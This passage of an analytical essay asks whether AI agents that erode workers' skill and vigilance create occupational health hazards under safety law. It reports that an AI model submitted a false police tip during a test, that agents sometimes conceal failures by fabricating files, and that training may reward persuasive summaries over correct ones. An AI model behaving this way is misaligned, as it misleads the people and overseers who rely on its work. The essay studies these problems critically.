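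These changes may have more ordinary explanations. Interruptions should rise anyway among users who have switched off approvals, because interrupting is the only way they can object. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen. Anthropic warns in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste. More importantly, the study counted how often people stepped in, but not how often they should have.

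### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw much of this together in their position paper of August 2026, where they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Policymakers and vendors treat a "human in the loop" as a safeguard. According to the paper, this safeguard weakens with use, because using and supervising agents erodes the vigilance, judgement and knowledge that a supervisor needs.

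The experiments above show that competent people miss errors in systems they supervise. There is also some evidence, from Mackworth's observers and Anthropic's testers, that people get worse at catching errors over a session, but a tired reviewer may be fine again the next morning. For a lasting decline over months or years, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into people who used AI to do a task rather than oversee it, and that evidence is mixed for experienced workers. Someone who reviews an agent's work carefully may get some practice from it, as an editor does from correcting other people's prose. Nobody has yet followed a group of overseers for long enough to find out.

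The most speculative part is a feedback loop in which careless approvals make later agents harder to oversee. Developers train many models on human feedback, and they often judge agents by whether users complain. Suppose the clerk approves any payment that comes with a confident summary, and the developer counts her approval as a success. Training could then reward confident summaries, whether or not the payments were right. The next version would write smoother reports, she would read them less closely, and her approvals would become even less informative. This could happen without anyone intending it, simply because the developer measured approval instead of correctness.

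Each link in the loop is plausible. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal failures, for instance by fabricating a file they could not find. But they don't trace the whole loop in any deployed agent, and they call it "potential". They also observe that developers are moving towards feedback from other AI systems, which they see as a further loss of human correction. This shift could also weaken the loop, because a tired clerk's approvals would count for less in training. A worker representative can leave the loop out of a case, because if staff are missing errors now, it doesn't matter whether next year's model learns from their approvals.

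The first of three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt. Their other evidence is weaker, consisting of users' own accounts of struggling to pay attention and a brain-recording study of people writing essays with AI, which did not test whether anyone could supervise an agent.

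Other critics would rely on better explanations and logs. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary but doubt that they are enough, because reading an explanation takes attention and the explanation itself may be wrong or anchor the reader's judgment. The X-ray experiment supports their doubt, as does the literature that Ahmed and colleagues review, in which overly detailed explanations can tire people and make them more likely to accept the AI's answer.

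The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to watch them. The paper replies that this would depend on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that regulations require human oversight now. Anthropic's experiment suggests a version of the objection that is harder to answer, which is that the agent need not be perfect if another machine checks it better than a person can. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding a human reviewer would have helped very little. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, reports that teams of people and AI tend to do worse than AI alone on judgements and decisions, though they do better at creating content.

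This objection seems right for the kinds of error that software recognises reliably. But a check for destructive commands can't confirm that a supplier delivered 450 boxes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include automated checks as a supplement to human review. An employer who wants to drop the human reviewer would have to show that the automated checks catch the errors that matter in that job.

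### A false police tip that went unnoticed

At about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. One page asked the public for information about the murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have seen someone "matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

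Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and published its account two days later. The police had not noticed the tip either, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

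Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the tip among cases that had minimal real-world effect. The spam filter may have helped limit the harm, since a detective who received the tip could have spent days on it.

The incident was a case of delayed detection, not deskilling. Anyone at Anthropic who had read that log entry would presumably have recognised the false witness statement at once. There is also no evidence that a reviewer was complacent or exhausted. The delay could have happened simply because nobody was assigned to read the logs promptly. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

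An accounts department can have the same gap. The clerk's agent records which delivery it looked at, but the record is useful only once someone reads it. If the clerk approves the payment for 500 boxes and the firm audits its accounts only once a quarter, the error could go undiscovered for as long as the false tip did, and by then the firm may struggle to recover the money.

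## Deciding whether these harms are psychosocial hazards

An accounts clerk who can no longer reconcile a ledger, or who approved a wrong payment after two hundred right ones, has no injury a doctor could treat. Anyone who wants her employer to assess this harm has to say what kind of hazard caused it. The obvious category is psychosocial, because the harm comes from how the employer arranged the work. Whether that category fits depends a good deal on whether the work makes her ill or only less capable.

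### The standard list of psychosocial factors

In 1986 a joint committee of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) defined psychosocial factors at work as interactions between a job and the person doing it. The job side includes its content, surroundings and organisation, and the personal side includes the worker's capacities, needs and life outside work. These interactions count if they may affect health, performance or job satisfaction through what the worker perceives and experiences. The definition easily covers the situation of a clerk whose job no longer uses her bookkeeping skills.

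However, the committee was defining factors, which can be good or bad for people. Karimova starts from the 1986 definition but counts a factor as a hazard only if it makes work-related stress more likely. A lawyer who relies on the 1986 wording should expect the other side to rely on this narrower test.

Karimova lists nine factors, taken from the ILO. The WHO (2022) guidelines on mental health at work list ten, because they separate working hours from workload. Five of the factors could cover the effects of delegating work to an agent.

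| Factor | What the lists include | How it could arise with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Job content | Little variety, under-use of skills, lack of the right skills | The clerk stops reconciling accounts and only approves the agent's work |
| Workload and pace | Too much or too little work, time pressure | She has 300 payments to approve before lunch |
| Job control | Little say over workload or how to do the job | Her manager decides that the agent will handle every complaint |
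| Role | Unclear or conflicting duties | Nobody has told her whether to check the delivery note or only the total |
| Career development | Poor investment in development, job insecurity | The trainee never gets to reconcile a ledger |

The remaining factors are equipment and surroundings, organisational culture, relationships at work, and conflict between work and home.

These lists name the under-use of skills as the hazard. Losing a skill is a result of that hazard, much as hearing loss is a result of noise. An employer who writes only "deskilling" in a risk assessment has recorded the harm but not its cause. It is more useful to write that the agent now does every reconciliation and that nobody in the department has done one by hand since March, because the employer can change that. The comparison with noise is imperfect, though, because hearing loss is plainly an injury and a lost skill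 may not be.

Karimova puts deskilling and the need to retrain under job content. Under job control she puts loss of the ability to make decisions, loss of meaningful work and a weaker belief in one's own abilities. Her table classifies risks described in earlier publications, so it is evidence for how to classify deskilling but not for how often it happens. *Cognitive automation* (Rosen, Donoghue and colleagues, 2022), a report for EU-OSHA, uses similar categories and includes job transformation and loss of autonomy among the psychosocial effects of automating mental work.

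Karimova also thinks that job control "acquires a whole new meaning" in digital workplaces and that OSH may need new factors to describe it. The new risks she examines are intrusive surveillance, reduced job autonomy, and excessive data collection with too little transparency. From studies of automation in general, she concludes that having little or no control over the technology threatens job control. Something similar can happen with an agent, although a clerk may lose operational control (the ability to understand, stop or correct the agent) while keeping her job control. Neither list includes operational control. A safety officer could record its loss under job control or unsuitable equipment, but would be adapting the list either way.

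Two standards give employers more practical wording. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its Management Standards on work-related stress in 2004, and ISO 45003, an international standard on psychological health at work, followed in 2021. David Sharp, who runs a safety training company, applies both to AI agents in the British Safety Council's *It's the autonomy, stupid*. He says the HSE's standard on control requires employers to consider how much say workers have in their work, and to encourage them to develop skills and use their initiative. If an employer gives an agent all the reconciliations, the clerk has few chances to develop skills or use initiative.

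Sharp uses ISO 45003 more to address autonomy and change than skill. The risk factors he takes from it include little control over methods, little influence over decisions and limited discretion over scheduling or priorities. He also expects the introduction of an always-on agent to count as a significant technological change under the standard, which calls for careful management of such changes. The HSE's wording is therefore more useful to a worker whose skills are fading than the parts of ISO 45003 that Sharp cites, which apply better when an employer introduces an agent suddenly and without consulting workers.

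### Karasek's model of demands and control

Much of the theory behind job control comes from *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (Karasek, 1979). The paper separated the load a job puts on people from their decision latitude, which is close to what OSH specialists now call job control. Earlier researchers had tended to treat every fixed feature of a job as a "demand", including the authority to make decisions. Decision latitude combines skill discretion, which is how far workers can use their skills, with decision authority, which is how far they can decide how to do the work.

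The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Demand/Control Model* (2011) describes a model in which a job's effects on workers depend on the combination of demands and control. Strain should be worst when demands are high and control is low, because people are under pressure and can do little about it. High demands with high control should lead people to learn. When both are low, the model predicts passivity and a "gradual loss of previously acquired skills".

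The encyclopaedia's examples come from American occupational data that predate AI agents, but they fit the accounts department well. It lists billing clerks among the passive jobs and inspectors, who check the output of other people or machines, among the high-strain ones. If the agent takes over most of the clerk's work and leaves her little to do, her job becomes more passive. If the employer then fills her day with approvals, her job starts to resemble the inspector's high-strain one.

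In Karasek's model, an established theory of work and health, learning and strain work through separate mechanisms. A worker representative can therefore cite it to show that badly designed jobs erode skill even in people who feel no stress. But the employer can also cite it to argue that lost skill and illness are different outcomes, and that safety law concerns only illness.

Agents may also weaken the link between the two parts of job control, skill discretion and decision authority. Researchers often combine them into one score because the most skilled workers have usually had the most say. A clerk with an agent might decide freely which complaints to settle, in what order and on what terms, while using hardly any of her own knowledge of accounts. In a combined score, her high authority could hide her low skill discretion. An employer who uses a job-control questionnaire should look at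 the two parts separately.

### How strongly low control is linked to ill health

Substantial evidence links low control at work to poor health. The WHO guidance that Karimova quotes associates low authority over one's own work with symptoms of mental health conditions, higher odds of suicide and more absence with a mental health diagnosis. Greater control is associated with less emotional exhaustion. In recent cohort studies of suicide, which follow workers over time, people under job strain (high demands combined with low control) had about 1.28 times the risk of other workers. Part of this difference may arise because people who are already unwell end up in worse jobs.

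The ILO estimates that five psychosocial risks together contribute to 840,088 deaths a year worldwide from cardiovascular disease and mental disorders (Fortune, 2026), but it would be a mistake to cite this figure in a case about deskilling. The five risks are job strain, an imbalance between effort and reward, job insecurity, long hours and bullying. Under-use of skills is not a separate item, and a clerk whose agent has left her with an easy, undemanding day is not under job strain. According to the encyclopaedia, the link between job strain and heart disease is also less consistent among white-collar workers, who are the most likely to delegate work to software agents.

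The evidence that bad jobs go with ill health is also stronger than the evidence that changing a job prevents it. WHO recommends that employers consider reorganising work to address psychosocial risks, but rates the supporting evidence as very low-certainty. An employer could reasonably doubt that giving the clerk back some reconciliations would improve her health, though it would probably improve her bookkeeping.

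A German survey bears more directly on technology and control. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) analysed telephone interviews from 2019 with 6,153 employees of private firms. Interviewers asked how often technology gave people instructions, for example about their next step. They asked separately about office and communication technology and about machines. The average answer was between "rarely" and "sometimes".

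With both kinds of technology, people who received more instructions had less freedom to organise their work, set its pace or choose how to do it, and they repeated the same steps more often. Receiving more instructions from machines was also associated with more physical exhaustion and more feelings of being drained, but not with emotional exhaustion. Receiving more instructions from office technology was not associated with any of the three. Karimova cites the survey for the view that too little autonomy is a long-term risk for mental illness, but the findings on office technology do not support a claim that strong.

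Niehaus and colleagues suggest that office workers may start with enough control to lose some without harm. The links were small even for machines, where a rise of one standard deviation in instructions went with a rise of about a tenth of a standard deviation in physical exhaustion. Only about one in six of the people approached took part, and they were interviewed at a single time, so cause and effect can't be separated. The survey also asked about technology that instructs people rather than taking instructions from them, and an agent that takes over the dullest part of a clerk's job may leave her with more control. Niehaus and colleagues review a study in which Fréour and colleagues held interviews in one organisation and found that digital tools that took over repetitive tasks did not reduce workers' autonomy and could increase it.

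This evidence supports treating low job control as a hazard in general, but it comes from other kinds of work. A safety officer who applies it to people supervising AI agents also needs evidence from their workplace about how the agent has changed their job demands, authority and skill.

### Four invented workers

Maria assessed insurance claims for twenty years. An agent now assesses them and she forwards its decisions. When the system failed for two days last month, she found that she could no longer value a flood claim, and she has slept badly since. A stress-based definition clearly covers her, because her job under-uses her skills and the harm is anxiety and lost sleep. *Digital technologies at work and psychosocial risks* (Urzí Brancati, 2024), a summary of EU-OSHA's research, similarly describes deskilling as a source of stress and uncertainty when people move from doing a task to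 monitoring a system. Maria's employer might dispute the cause of her poor sleep, but employers also dispute the causes of stress in cases that don't involve AI.

Aisha is a software engineer whose skills have not declined. She has to review 250 changes a day from a group of agents, at a pace her manager sets, and by evening she has a headache and is approving changes she has barely read. The stress-based definition covers her as well, under workload. Urzí Brancati reports that cognitive overload came up more often than any other risk in EU-OSHA's case studies of robotics and AI, and links it to the effort of monitoring complex systems. The health evidence is also strongest for jobs like Aisha's, with high demands and little control over the pace, so her representative does not need to mention deskilling.

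But the law could relieve Aisha's stress without protecting her oversight. Her manager might cut the number of reviews, or tell her to stop worrying and approve anything that passes the automatic tests. Either change would make her feel better, so both might be acceptable under a definition concerned only with her health, even though the second abandons the human check.

Tom used to run a payroll himself and now leaves it to an AI agent. He can no longer work out a part-timer's holiday pay, but he doesn't mind. He goes home at five, sleeps well and gives his job top marks in the staff survey. The HSE defines stress as an adverse reaction to "excessive pressure or other types of demand". Tom has no such reaction, so he isn't stressed under this definition.

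Tom's representative can still argue that his job may be a hazard before it upsets him, just as a saw without a guard is a hazard before it cuts anyone. If the agent fails on the day before payday, Tom will face an urgent demand that he can't meet. Maria was probably content too until her system went down. On this reasoning, the definition covers Tom's job however he feels about it now. The employer can reply that the risk is low, perhaps because an outside payroll firm would step in, and a low risk justifies only modest measures.

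Some reasons to protect Tom's skill don't depend on stress. WHO describes mental health as a state of well-being that lets people realise their abilities, learn and work well, and cope with stress. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Theories of Job Stress*, a 1975 ILO resolution stated that work should allow people to develop their personal capabilities, and guidelines from London's Tavistock Institute had included learning on the job as early as 1963. These are good principles for designing jobs but weaker grounds for ordering an employer to act, because Tom isn't ill and almost everyone has some ability that their job doesn't develop.

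Daniel works in a pharmacy, where an agent prepares the labels for repeat prescriptions. One day it labels a weekly tablet as a daily one. Daniel is rested and knows the drug, and he would have got the dose right if he had written the label himself. But the agent has been right for months, and he approves the label. A customer takes the tablets daily for a week and ends up in hospital.

This is the most serious of the four harms, and a definition based on the worker's stress doesn't cover it. Daniel felt no stress before the mistake. He may well feel some afterwards, particularly if his employer blames him for the agent's error, which Sadowski lists as a risk under trust between workers and management. But an employer who treated the incident as purely psychosocial might offer Daniel counselling and leave the labelling unchanged. The customer's protection has to come from the duties employers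 owe to people who don't work for them.

### Cognitive safety and the risk of dilution

Some safety specialists want categories that fit AI better. Sadowski argues that algorithms can create psychosocial hazards directly, and proposes "algorithmic hygiene", a counterpart to industrial hygiene that would link features of an algorithm to effects on health. He lists the case in which workers rarely have to take control, which fits Tom's job fairly well. However, he defines psychosocial hazards by the stress they cause and the illness that follows, so under his framework it is still hard to classify Tom's job as a hazard when Tom is content. Sadowski based the framework on an informal literature review and conversations with other specialists, and offers it as a starting point for research.

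Occupational Health & Safety's *AI and the New Frontier of Cognitive Safety*, a trade-press article from May 2026, goes further by proposing "cognitive safety" as a third layer of workplace safety, alongside physical and procedural safety. Safety systems have long relied on human judgement as the last safeguard, and workers who stop questioning an AI system's output weaken that safeguard whether or not they feel stressed. The British Safety Council's *AI is changing what is expected of humans at work* reports a similar worry that people who no longer do routine tasks may be less able to deal with emergencies. A duty to protect cognitive safety would plainly cover Tom and Daniel.

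Counting every lost competence as a hazard might also make the category far too broad. Employers would need a risk assessment before buying even a simple tool such as a calculator. Safety officers and inspectors have limited time, and in many countries they already spend less of it on psychosocial risks than on physical ones. An employer who has to document fading spreadsheet skills may pay less attention to bullying or exhausting shifts. Specialists in training and quality control can also deal with lost competence without calling it a hazard.

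The new category could hurt the workers it is meant to protect. The article suggests tracking whether people verify AI output, how quickly they decide, whether they keep trying without AI and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. An employer who logged all of this for each person would be doing the kind of intrusive monitoring that Karimova treats as a psychosocial risk.

The dilution objection is right about calculators. It is much weaker where a lost skill could lead to illness or injury, and this seems a reasonable place to draw the line. An employer would have to assess a loss of skill or oversight if it resulted from how the employer arranged the work and could plausibly lead to someone's ill health or injury. Maria's and Aisha's cases meet both conditions because of stress, and Daniel's does because the customer could be harmed. Tom's meets them only if someone can explain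 who would be hurt when the payroll fails, and how badly.

Workplaces with physical dangers may not need a new category of hazard. Suppose an agent runs the valves in a chemical plant and an operator must stop it if the pressure climbs. The hazard is the pressurised chemical, and the operator is one of the safeguards against it. If she can no longer read the gauges well enough to know when to step in, her employer has lost that safeguard, just as if a relief valve had rusted shut. An inspector can ask about her skill as part of the ordinary chemical risk assessment, without asking whether she feels stressed.

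The accounts department has no pressurised chemical. If the clerk overpays a supplier for 50 boxes, the firm loses money, but that alone gives a safety inspector no reason to intervene. A worker representative would have to show that the reviews are wearing the clerk out, or that losing her skill is making her anxious or probably will when the agent stops working.

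## Finding the employer's duty in general safety law

A worker representative who can show that an AI agent is harming people still needs a law that obliges the employer to act. Most countries' general safety laws are much older than AI agents and don't mention them, but these laws mostly set the results employers must achieve and let them decide how. An employer who must keep work safe has to do so whether the danger comes from a forklift truck or from software. Karimova makes this argument, describing OSH legislation as a results-based framework with some required procedures, such as consulting workers about new technology.

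How much a law can do for people who work with agents depends on whether it covers mental health, protects skill for its own sake, and protects people outside the workforce. Maria, the claims assessor who has slept badly since she found she could no longer value a flood claim, needs a law that covers mental health. Tom, who has forgotten how to run a payroll and is content with that, probably needs one that protects skill. The pharmacy customer who took a weekly tablet every day, after Daniel approved the agent's wrong label, needed a law that protects the public.

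### Seven laws compared

The ILO's *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981), usually called Convention 155, binds only the countries that have ratified it, which must implement it through their own laws. The European Union's *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), or Framework Directive, also works through national law. According to OSHwiki, EU-OSHA's online encyclopaedia, such directives set a minimum that member states may exceed. The directive is still in force, and its current consolidated text dates from 2008.

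Norway and Sweden have gone beyond the minimum on job design. The English version of Norway's main safety statute, the *Working Environment Act*, published by the labour inspectorate Arbeidstilsynet, includes amendments up to June 2025. The English translation of the Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977) includes amendments only up to 2014, but the job-design provision quoted below remains in *Section 1 of The Swedish Work Environment Act*, a translation of the 2023 version.

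Most Australian states and territories, and the federal government, have each adopted the country's model Work Health and Safety Act. Safe Work Australia (2022), the national policy body, added regulations on psychosocial risks to the model, but noted that the model laws had always applied to them. The federal version, the Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Managing Psychosocial Risk and Other Measures) Regulations* (2023), took effect that April. New South Wales's regulations are numbered the same way, and Victoria has its own, according to AICD's *The psychosocial regulatory landscape*, a guide for company directors. The wording may change again, since Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review discussion paper* (2025) reopened the model laws for comment and has sections on digital workplaces and psychosocial hazards.

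The UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets out an employer's duty to employees in section 2 and to everyone else in section 3. The nearest US equivalent is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which applies where no specific safety standard does.

| Law | Does it cover mental health? | Does it protect skill as such? | Does it protect people other than workers? |
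|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 155 | Yes, where it is directly related to safety and hygiene at work | No, though training counts as a means to safety | No separate duty to the public |
| EU Framework Directive | Not by name, but the duty covers health "in every aspect related to the work" | No, though employers must try to alleviate monotonous work | Not through the employer's general duty; workers must take care of others |
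| Norway | Yes | Partly, through professional development and responsibility | Contractors and others who work there, but not customers |
| Sweden | Yes | Partly, but employers need only make efforts | Others at a shared workplace, but not customers |
| Australia | Yes | No, though job design counts as a source of risk | Yes |
| UK | Not by name, but the regulator applies the duty to work-related stress | No, though employers must provide training needed for safety | Yes |
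| US general duty clause | Barely | No | No |

The American clause is the weakest of these laws for a case about agents. It requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, employees "death or serious physical harm". Maria's lost sleep is not serious physical harm, and her representative would struggle to show that deskilling is a recognised hazard because OSH specialists have only begun to study it. The clause is more useful where an agent's error could injure workers directly. In the chemical plant where an agent runs the valves, the pressurised chemical is the recognised hazard, and the operator's lost skill helps explain why it is likely to hurt someone.

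### Protecting the worker's health

The first legal route starts from the employer's duty to the worker. Deskilling is relevant to that duty through job design, because a job that deskills people by leaving them only an agent's output to approve may also make them ill.

Maria's representative could build such a case from the Framework Directive. Article 5 requires Maria's employer to ensure her safety and health in every aspect related to the work. Article 6 requires employers to adapt work, including working methods, to the individual, particularly to alleviate monotonous work and work at a set pace and to reduce their effect on health. Maria now does little except forward the agent's decisions, which most people would find monotonous. The employer must also assess the risks that can't be avoided and tackle them at source. Because the duty is meant to prevent illness, the representative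 doesn't have to prove that the agent caused Maria's insomnia before asking for an assessment, but she does have to explain plausibly how the job could harm someone's health.

The directive does not name mental health, but "health" without qualification naturally includes it. An employer who argued otherwise would have a weak case on the text, though the argument has some practical force. In a 2022 resolution cited by Karimova, the European Parliament complained that member states lack common binding standards on psychosocial risks, which leaves workers with unequal protection. An employer in Australia could not make the argument, because *Managing psychosocial hazards*, a guide from the federal safety regulator Comcare, confirms that "health" in the Act means physical and psychological health.

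Aisha, the software engineer who has to review 250 changes a day from a group of agents, has the easiest case under most of these laws. Her manager sets the pace, which the Framework Directive treats as something to alleviate. The Norwegian Act requires employers to manage psychosocial factors, including workload and time pressure that leave too little time for the work. Karimova also cites the recommendation accompanying Convention 155, under which employers should take all reasonably practicable measures to eliminate excessive mental fatigue. Recommendations aren't binding, but "excessive mental fatigue" describes Aisha's condition in the evenings fairly well.

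The directive also requires Aisha's employer to give measures that protect everyone priority over measures for individuals. Slowing the rate of changes for the whole team would therefore take priority over a stress-management course for Aisha.

Skill is harder to protect this way because the directive's training duty covers only safety and health. Employers must train workers when they introduce new technology, adapt the training to new or changed risks and repeat it periodically if necessary, all during working hours and at no charge to workers. But Maria's employer could meet this duty by teaching her to recognise overload and report it. A refresher course in valuing flood claims would count only if someone's health or safety depended on her being able to value them. Practice in reading the gauges does count for the operator in the chemical plant, and her employer must also consider her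 capabilities with regard to health and safety when giving her the task.

#### Professional development in Norway and Sweden

The Norwegian and Swedish Acts come closest to protecting skill directly. Under Arbeidstilsynet's *Section 4-2. Requirements regarding arrangement, participation and development*, Norwegian employers must arrange work so that employees can develop professionally and personally. They must also emphasise self-determination, influence and professional responsibility, and as far as possible give people variety and an awareness of how their tasks fit together. An accounts clerk who sees only the agent's two-line reports has little awareness of how the tasks fit together.

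The Swedish provision is similar but weaker. Employers must make efforts to ensure that working conditions provide opportunities for personal and professional development, independence and professional responsibility, so an employer who tried and failed might have complied. The same section has a stricter duty to design technology, work organisation and job content so that they don't subject employees to strain or stress that may lead to "illness or accidents". Employers must also avoid or limit closely controlled or restricted conditions of work, which could help a clerk who spends her day approving payments in a fixed order at a fixed rate. Legislationline's *Swedish Work Environment Act* (1977), an older commentary, explains that the Act covers job content as well as accidents and ill health, and that work should bring people variety, satisfaction and personal development.

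Tom's representative could use the Norwegian provision without showing that he is ill or likely to become ill. But the employer could reply that Tom can develop other skills, perhaps by learning to configure the payroll agent or advise managers on pensions. That would be a reasonable answer, because the section protects a person's opportunity to develop but not the specific skills he already has.

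The trainee in the accounts department has a better argument than Tom. If the agent does every reconciliation, the trainee can't learn the central skill of his profession at work, and his employer would have to explain what professional development the job offers instead. Section 4-2 therefore seems more useful to workers who never acquire a skill than to those who lose one.

The same section gives employees some influence before the damage occurs. Norwegian employers must keep staff informed about the systems used to plan and perform work, train staff to understand those systems, and let staff take part in designing them. An agent that settles invoices is presumably such a system, so the accounts staff could ask for a screen that shows the delivery note beside the invoice, or for people to keep doing some of the reconciliations.

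Employers who work from a checklist can easily overlook all this. L&E Global's *Clarification of Requirements for the Psychosocial Working Environment Act* (2025), from an alliance of employment law firms, reports that the Norwegian inspectorate found employers often treated the psychosocial factors named in section 4-3 as a complete list. The section now also names unclear or conflicting demands, emotional demands, workload and support, and it introduces these four with the word "include" to keep the list open. Under-use of skills is not among them, so a safety officer who assesses only those four would miss it, along with the duties in section 4-2.

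#### Psychological harm under Australian law

Australian law has no equivalent right to professional development, but its definition of a psychosocial hazard suits deskilling better than the narrower definitions based on stress. It covers hazards that arise from the design or management of work, the work environment, plant or people's behaviour, and that "may cause psychological harm". The word "may" supports the argument that Tom's job can be a hazard before it upsets him, but his representative would still have to show that the harm would be more than brief distress.

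Employers choosing measures under these regulations must consider how long, how often and how severely a hazard affects people, and how hazards combine. For example, if a clerk has quiet mornings and a hundred approval requests after lunch, a safety officer must consider the whole day, even if each part might seem tolerable on its own.

### Protecting people the work could injure

Another legal route focuses on the person a missed error could hurt. It doesn't depend on whether the worker feels stressed, so it can deal with Daniel's pharmacy.

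Section 3 of the UK Act requires employers to run their business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, they don't expose people outside their employment to health or safety risks. Those people clearly include a pharmacy's customers. The section concerns exposure to risk, so an inspector can act before anyone is harmed. The duty still applies even though the mistake began in a vendor's software, because the pharmacy chose to use the agent and decided how Daniel would check it.

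To use this route, a representative or inspector would have to explain how an error could reach the customer. In Daniel's case this is simple, because nobody else checks a label after he approves it. If the pharmacy says that Daniel's review is the safeguard, the inspector could ask for evidence that the review works, given what the mammography and X-ray experiments found about how skilled people respond to a machine's wrong answer.

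The pharmacy can reply that the agent has made customers safer. Suppose the staff used to mislabel three prescriptions in 10,000, and Daniel and the agent together let through only one. The pharmacy would then have a strong case for keeping the agent, even though Daniel catches fewer of the errors that remain.

But the law requires what is reasonably practicable, and being safer than last year may not be enough. In British law, employers can weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and can leave it alone only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Daniel might be able to prevent half the remaining errors by spending ten seconds per prescription writing down the dose before he sees the label. If so, the pharmacy would find it hard to justify not asking him to do this for dangerous drugs, though it might more easily justify skipping the step for hand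 cream.

The same reasoning applies to passengers. A bus company's AI agent might plan the fleet's maintenance and postpone a brake inspection because it misread a mileage record. If the mechanic who signs off on the plan no longer reads it, the company has exposed its passengers to a risk that an effective human check could have prevented.

This route protects the check, and it protects the worker's skill only as far as the check depends on that skill. If the pharmacy installed software that compared every label with the original prescription and caught more errors than Daniel, the pharmacy could meet its duty to customers while his knowledge of doses faded. Customers would be better off, but Daniel would have to rely on the pharmacy's duty to protect his own health, if the change affected it.

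#### Where a worker's exhaustion endangers others

The Australian laws give outsiders similar protection. According to Comcare's guide, the Act covers workers and other people whom the work may put at risk. The psychosocial regulations also connect the two routes. A hazard counts as psychosocial only if it can cause psychological harm, but a psychosocial *risk* is a risk from such a hazard to the health or safety of "a worker or other person".

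Suppose the pharmacy gave Daniel so many labels to approve that the work could exhaust him. The workload would be a psychosocial hazard, and the danger of his missing a wrong dose and hurting a customer would arguably be a psychosocial risk, to be managed in the same assessment as his exhaustion. This argument fails when Daniel is rested, as he was in the original example, and the customer then has to rely on the Act's general duty. A lawyer should also present the argument as an interpretation of the wording, since the regulations don't specifically cover tired people supervising software.

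#### The gap in European law

The Framework Directive gives Daniel's customer much less protection, because its general duty on employers concerns the safety and health of workers. It does require each worker to take care, as far as possible, of other people affected by what he does or fails to do at work. On its own, this would make Daniel responsible for the customer's safety. But his obligation depends on the training and instructions his employer has given him, and the directive adds that workers' obligations don't affect the principle of the employer's responsibility.

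One provision on emergencies gives outsiders a little more protection. Employers must ensure that workers who face serious and imminent danger to themselves or others, and can't reach their superior, are able to take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences. This applies to an operator alone on a night shift when the agent lets the pressure climb. However, what counts as appropriate depends on the worker's own knowledge and equipment, and the directive doesn't specify how much knowledge she should have. The provision also doesn't help Daniel, who sees no danger when he approves the label.

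The Norwegian and Swedish Acts extend some protection to contractors and others who work on the employer's site, but not to customers. In much of Europe, a case about patients or passengers will therefore have to rely on other national rules, such as those on medicines or transport. This is a serious limit on OSH law, because losing the ability to oversee AI agents does the most harm in these cases.

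Ordinary safety law applies if the missed error would injure a colleague, because every law in the table, including the American one, gives workers some protection from physical injury. It therefore covers an agent that directs a crane, even where it may not cover an agent that labels a customer's medicine.

### Harms outside both routes

Neither route covers an error that costs only money, such as the clerk's overpayment for 50 boxes. Contracts, audit rules and the law of negligence deal with such losses, however large they are.

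The overpayment may still be useful evidence that the clerk's workload is too heavy, which her employer has to assess for the sake of her health. But the law then requires the employer to deal with the workload, not to get its payments right.

Some errors are harder to classify as safety risks. Imagine that Maria's agent wrongly refuses a family's flood claim, and she forwards the refusal because she can no longer tell that it is wrong. The family loses money, and may also spend the winter in a damp house or become depressed. In Australia, where health includes psychological health and the employer's duty extends to people other than workers, a lawyer could argue that the insurer had put the family's health at risk. The argument gets weaker with each step between the refusal and the illness, and the family would probably do better to complain to an insurance regulator.

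These laws also mostly do not cover a loss of skill that harms nobody, though the Norwegian and Swedish provisions on professional development are exceptions. Tom's loss of skill may be harmless while he stays content and an outside firm can step in.

### Assessing risks that appear after an agent arrives

Even where a duty exists, it may not suit a technology whose risks emerge as people use it. Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue (2023), in *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers*, argued that the EU's existing and proposed rules were inadequate for the psychosocial risks of software that manages people. Karimova quotes their explanation that some risks from AI "may only become apparent in the context of use", while safety regulation concentrates on the design phase. They found this focus in every instrument they examined, including the Framework Directive and ISO 45003.

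That criticism was about management by AI, but it arguably applies even better to delegation. When the accounts department first installs its agent, the clerk is skilled and suspicious, so an assessment made that week would find a competent reviewer who reads everything. Any risk would come later, as she lost practice and checked less because the agent kept being right.

The US CDC's *Algorithms and the Future of Work* describes a related problem with self-learning algorithms. They can change how they make decisions while in operation, so their makers and users may not fully understand them, and this can make new risks harder to assess. An office agent can cause the same problem even if it doesn't learn while in use. The vendor might replace the underlying model overnight, and the clerk could face a different pattern of mistakes the next morning with no visible change on the screen.

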